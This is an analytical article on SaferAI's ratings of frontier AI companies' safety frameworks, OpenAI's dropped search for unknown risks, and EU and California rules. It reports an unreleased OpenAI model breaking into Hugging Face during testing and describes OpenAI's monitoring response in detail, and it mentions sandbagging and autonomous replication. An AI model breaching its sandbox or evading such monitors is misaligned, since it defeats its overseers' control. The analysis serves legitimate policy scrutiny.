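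This is a good answer for a regulator or customer who needs something to hold the company to, because a company can stop a search it never promised when a deadline approaches, and nobody outside would know. It is less useful for someone who wants to know which company is most likely to catch a new hazard. For that purpose, it matters whether a company publishes detailed accounts of its testing, but a company that does so can get the same zero as one that publishes nothing.

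SaferAI also can't tell a good search from a poor one. Under its checklist, a company must justify its team's time, access and expertise, which should expose the emptiest promises. But graders see only the company's description of the search, and a company could write a convincing description and then appoint testers who miss obvious problems. So even a score of 100% on this criterion would be evidence that the company has made a serious commitment, but not that its search works.

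### SaferAI's standard and its role at G42

Three of the paper's six authors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also helped write the risk management framework that the criteria come from. SaferAI calls this benchmark aspirational and says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It defends the choice by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect the kind of assurance from AI that they get from aviation or nuclear power. It adds that many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey, and that some resemble provisions of the EU's Code of Practice.

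Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes another standard, with seven criteria graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues argue that criteria such as "robustness" leave open what a company must do to meet them, and that their own 65 criteria are more specific. They expect a framework that scores well on their criteria to do well on the rubric too, but they haven't tested this.

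The weights are also SaferAI's own judgement. The weight given to the search for unknown risks hardly affects the current ranking, because almost all the companies score zero for that search. It would matter if one of them made a full commitment, which would add five points. That would lift OpenAI to 38%, ahead of Anthropic, or move Google DeepMind from fifth place to third.

SaferAI's work for G42 is a more direct conflict of interest. G42 finished third overall and second on governance, and scored 90% for both its management risk committee and its commitment to external audits. An organisation that helps write a framework is likely to know what its own graders look for, even if the graders are scrupulous. SaferAI disclosed the work, which helps, but it could also have asked an outsider to grade G42.

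The scores for unknown risks, however, show little sign of favouritism. SaferAI helped write G42's framework but gave it 7%, so even that framework lacks the commitment that SaferAI wants from everyone.

### Comparison with other ratings

Other assessors rank some companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also rated Google DeepMind higher than Meta.

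Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating covers. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after deployment, while Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also cover safety research and model cards, so Google DeepMind can earn credit there for work it hasn't committed to in its framework. This explanation is plausible, though a one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings is too small to matter much.

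The Future of Life Institute's index covers 33 indicators in six areas and can include companies that have no safety framework. Its winter edition noted that Chinese companies had stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators, because of domestic rules on content labelling and incident reporting. SaferAI grades only companies that have published a framework, so its ratings can't reflect this.

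The ratings agree more closely about the frameworks themselves. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies still lacked independent oversight, transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds. In the summer 2026 edition, which covers newer frameworks than SaferAI scored, the institute describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and credits it with commitments to third-party audits. But it concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

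## How AI companies have responded

Google DeepMind is the only company that responded to SaferAI's ratings in the coverage by TIME and Semafor. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, quotes no company on the first edition of the ratings. When TIME covered the second edition in July 2025, Anthropic did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment, and the article includes no statement from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

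A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that "these recent reports don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". The statement doesn't mention unknown risks. The spokesperson was responding to both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which had published its own grades the same day. The objection is accurate about SaferAI, which reads only the frameworks, but less convincing against the institute, whose reviewers also read research papers and news reports, accepted non-public data from the companies, and still gave Google a C minus. Campos didn't dispute that Google DeepMind does good safety research, but complained that the company makes few solid commitments and had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information.

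A higher score isn't evidence that a company was responding to SaferAI either. In October 2024, just after xAI scored zero, Campos told Chow he hoped the company would publish something within six months. xAI published a framework and scored 18% in the next edition. But it had promised one at the Seoul summit, months before SaferAI rated any company, so the rating may have made no difference.

### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

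OpenAI once promised a search much like the one SaferAI wants. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risk domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision, but it called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to "continually run a process for identification and analysis" of unknown categories of catastrophic risk.

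In a short passage on this workstream, OpenAI said it would keep assessing whether to add a category and how to define its risk levels, helped by following new research and monitoring how people misused its models. Both activities could reveal a new risk domain, but neither involves experts probing an unreleased model, and the passage gives no budget or method.

SaferAI assessed the Beta in January 2024 and sent its comments to OpenAI. It praised OpenAI for covering unknown unknowns, which it said "evaluation-based frameworks are not able to catch by default". It also made ten suggestions, but did not ask in any of them how OpenAI would search for such risks. The closest was a proposal to add outsiders to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks for OpenAI's leadership, to reduce the company's blind spots. SaferAI's standard on this point was therefore fairly lenient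 in 2024. Under its later checklist, the same passage would score well below full marks, though probably above Amazon's 10%.

### What replaced it

OpenAI dropped the workstream in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that SaferAI scored at 0% for unknown risks, begins from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

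- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using existing tools without frontier AI.
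- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

These questions are sensible for a risk that somebody has already described. They don't help find new risks, because an unknown risk has no identified pathway and no test. The second criterion can also exclude a known risk because nobody has worked out how to measure it.

OpenAI partly makes up for this with five "Research Categories", which don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. They include sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and autonomous replication. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them. It also reviews its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns "significant new information". A new risk can therefore enter the framework once someone discovers it, but the framework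 no longer assigns anyone to discover new risks. Its red-teaming provisions concern known capability thresholds, safeguards and the company's own security.

OpenAI has given no specific reason for deleting the workstream. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which would fit the deletion, but the phrase describes the whole revision. In the change log, OpenAI lists twelve key changes and explains some fairly small ones, such as removing the "low" and "medium" risk levels and giving less priority to safety drills, but doesn't mention the workstream. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need change logs with reasons to tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment, and OpenAI's log doesn't give them enough information to judge this deletion.

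Some critics of OpenAI welcomed the removal of the workstream. AI Lab Watch's post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise scathing about the company's reliability, supports the deletion because the idea "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The post gives no evidence for this. If the post is right, OpenAI removed a promise it wasn't keeping, and a rating based on the Beta's text would have given it credit for that promise. But an employee or journalist can use even a neglected promise to ask what the workstream has found. The claim that OpenAI ignored the idea is stronger than the claim that it never made sense, because following research and watching for misuse are not obviously senseless.

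### Revisions at other companies

Meta's framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, contains more explicit risk modelling. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes it has chosen and maps "the potential causal pathways" that could produce them. One of these outcomes is the automated compromise of a large corporate network that follows best security practice. Like a fault tree, this method can reveal new routes to a listed harm, but it depends on Meta having listed the right harms.

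Other revisions have removed specific commitments. In August 2025, xAI dropped its draft framework's numerical capability thresholds from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Anthropic narrowed its commitments on insider threats days before releasing its Claude 4 models, a change that Campos described to TIME as "very bad process".

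Companies have continued to weaken their safety commitments since SaferAI's assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker pause commitments, or none, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts". A company that no longer promises to stop at a threshold it defined in advance has even less reason to feel bound to stop when a tester finds a previously unknown hazard.

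### What OpenAI does in practice

OpenAI's testing has gone further than its written promises. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI cites its GPT-4o testing as an example of how outside experts inform its risk assessments. Its own framework offers third-party evaluation of tracked capabilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and testers are available. If OpenAI had committed there to time and access similar to what GPT-4o's testers had, it would have met a good part of SaferAI's checklist.

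While being tested in summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, which were internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The monitoring had not covered every test in which a model could use tools.

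OpenAI could have expected some of this. It already tracked cybersecurity in its 2025 framework, where it warned that a model able to get past sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems) could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But for models with "High" cyber capability, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment. The breach happened earlier, in testing. OpenAI had identified the domain and the general route but was wrong about when the danger would begin. Red teamers who were free to explore might have found the gap by trying to get a model out of its test environment. OpenAI might also have found it by reading its existing risk model more cautiously.

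OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, so detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power used for the activity it covers.

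Monitoring a security boundary could catch some unknown risks, because it doesn't require predicting how a model will cross the boundary. OpenAI also plans to have its own models continuously attack its defences to find new routes within a known domain. These measures would probably miss a harm that crosses no security boundary, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations, but its announcement doesn't include a plan to bring back the search for new categories of risk.

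### The case for flexibility

The companies' best argument for loose wording is that the science is young. In its Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI called its risk thresholds speculative and said it would refine them. A company that commits to a detailed method may find a year later that the method measures the wrong thing. Pace is also a problem, because months of expert probing before every release would not fit OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that keep up, with occasional deeper investigations.

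Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty", but argue that a framework should let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a risk materialises. These groups can't do so if the company says only that it will act "as appropriate" and doesn't specify who decides. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account.

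Uncertainty is a good reason to keep thresholds and test methods open to change, but not to avoid promising a search for new risks. A company can commit people and time to that search without knowing what they will find or fixing how they work. If anything, a company needs the search more when it has less confidence in its existing list of risks.

The objection about pace is stronger, because SaferAI wants the search to happen before deployment. AI Lab Watch argues in a post that delaying a release is costly and usually unnecessary, and that a company would do better to leave a safety buffer than to rush all its tests before release. This can work for a measured capability, because the company acts while a model is still some way below the danger level, but a company can't leave a buffer below a threshold that doesn't exist yet. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to run a full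 open-ended search for each major new model and a lighter one for updates, and to publish how much time the testers had.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined in July 2025, so it must show compliance by other means.

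The Code comes closer to SaferAI's principle than any of the frameworks SaferAI scored. Signatories must identify systemic risks through a structured process that starts from broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. They must always include four specific risks, but can't limit their search to them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Their model evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

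OpenAI presents its compliance in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, too late to be included in SaferAI's scores. The company says it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, and lists the four processes in the Code. It had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying such risks didn't fit its criteria, and had moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research categories. The new document covers all of these again, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to address it mainly by monitoring after release.

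| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; autonomy | Cyber; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control |
| Level of harm | Many people dead or severely harmed, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
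| How new risks enter | A continual process to find unknown categories | Periodic review, or review after significant new information | "Structured processes", with no stated search for unlisted categories |

The new document doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new document's section on risk assessment, OpenAI mentions expert red teaming only as further evidence on whether a model has reached a known threshold. But the public text summarizes the framework that OpenAI prepares under the Code, so the AI Office may see unpublished plans for open-ended testing.

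California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires much less on this point, because developers don't have to look for catastrophic risks beyond those it lists. Large developers, defined by the computing power they use for training and annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. The law defines these risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways: a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

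Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives companies a reason not to promise an open-ended search for unknown risks, because they could be fined for skipping the search only if they had promised it.

California's SB 53 makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to explain why it ended its search for unknown unknowns. OpenAI might not have to explain a similar deletion from its Preparedness Framework today, because it designates a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the law.
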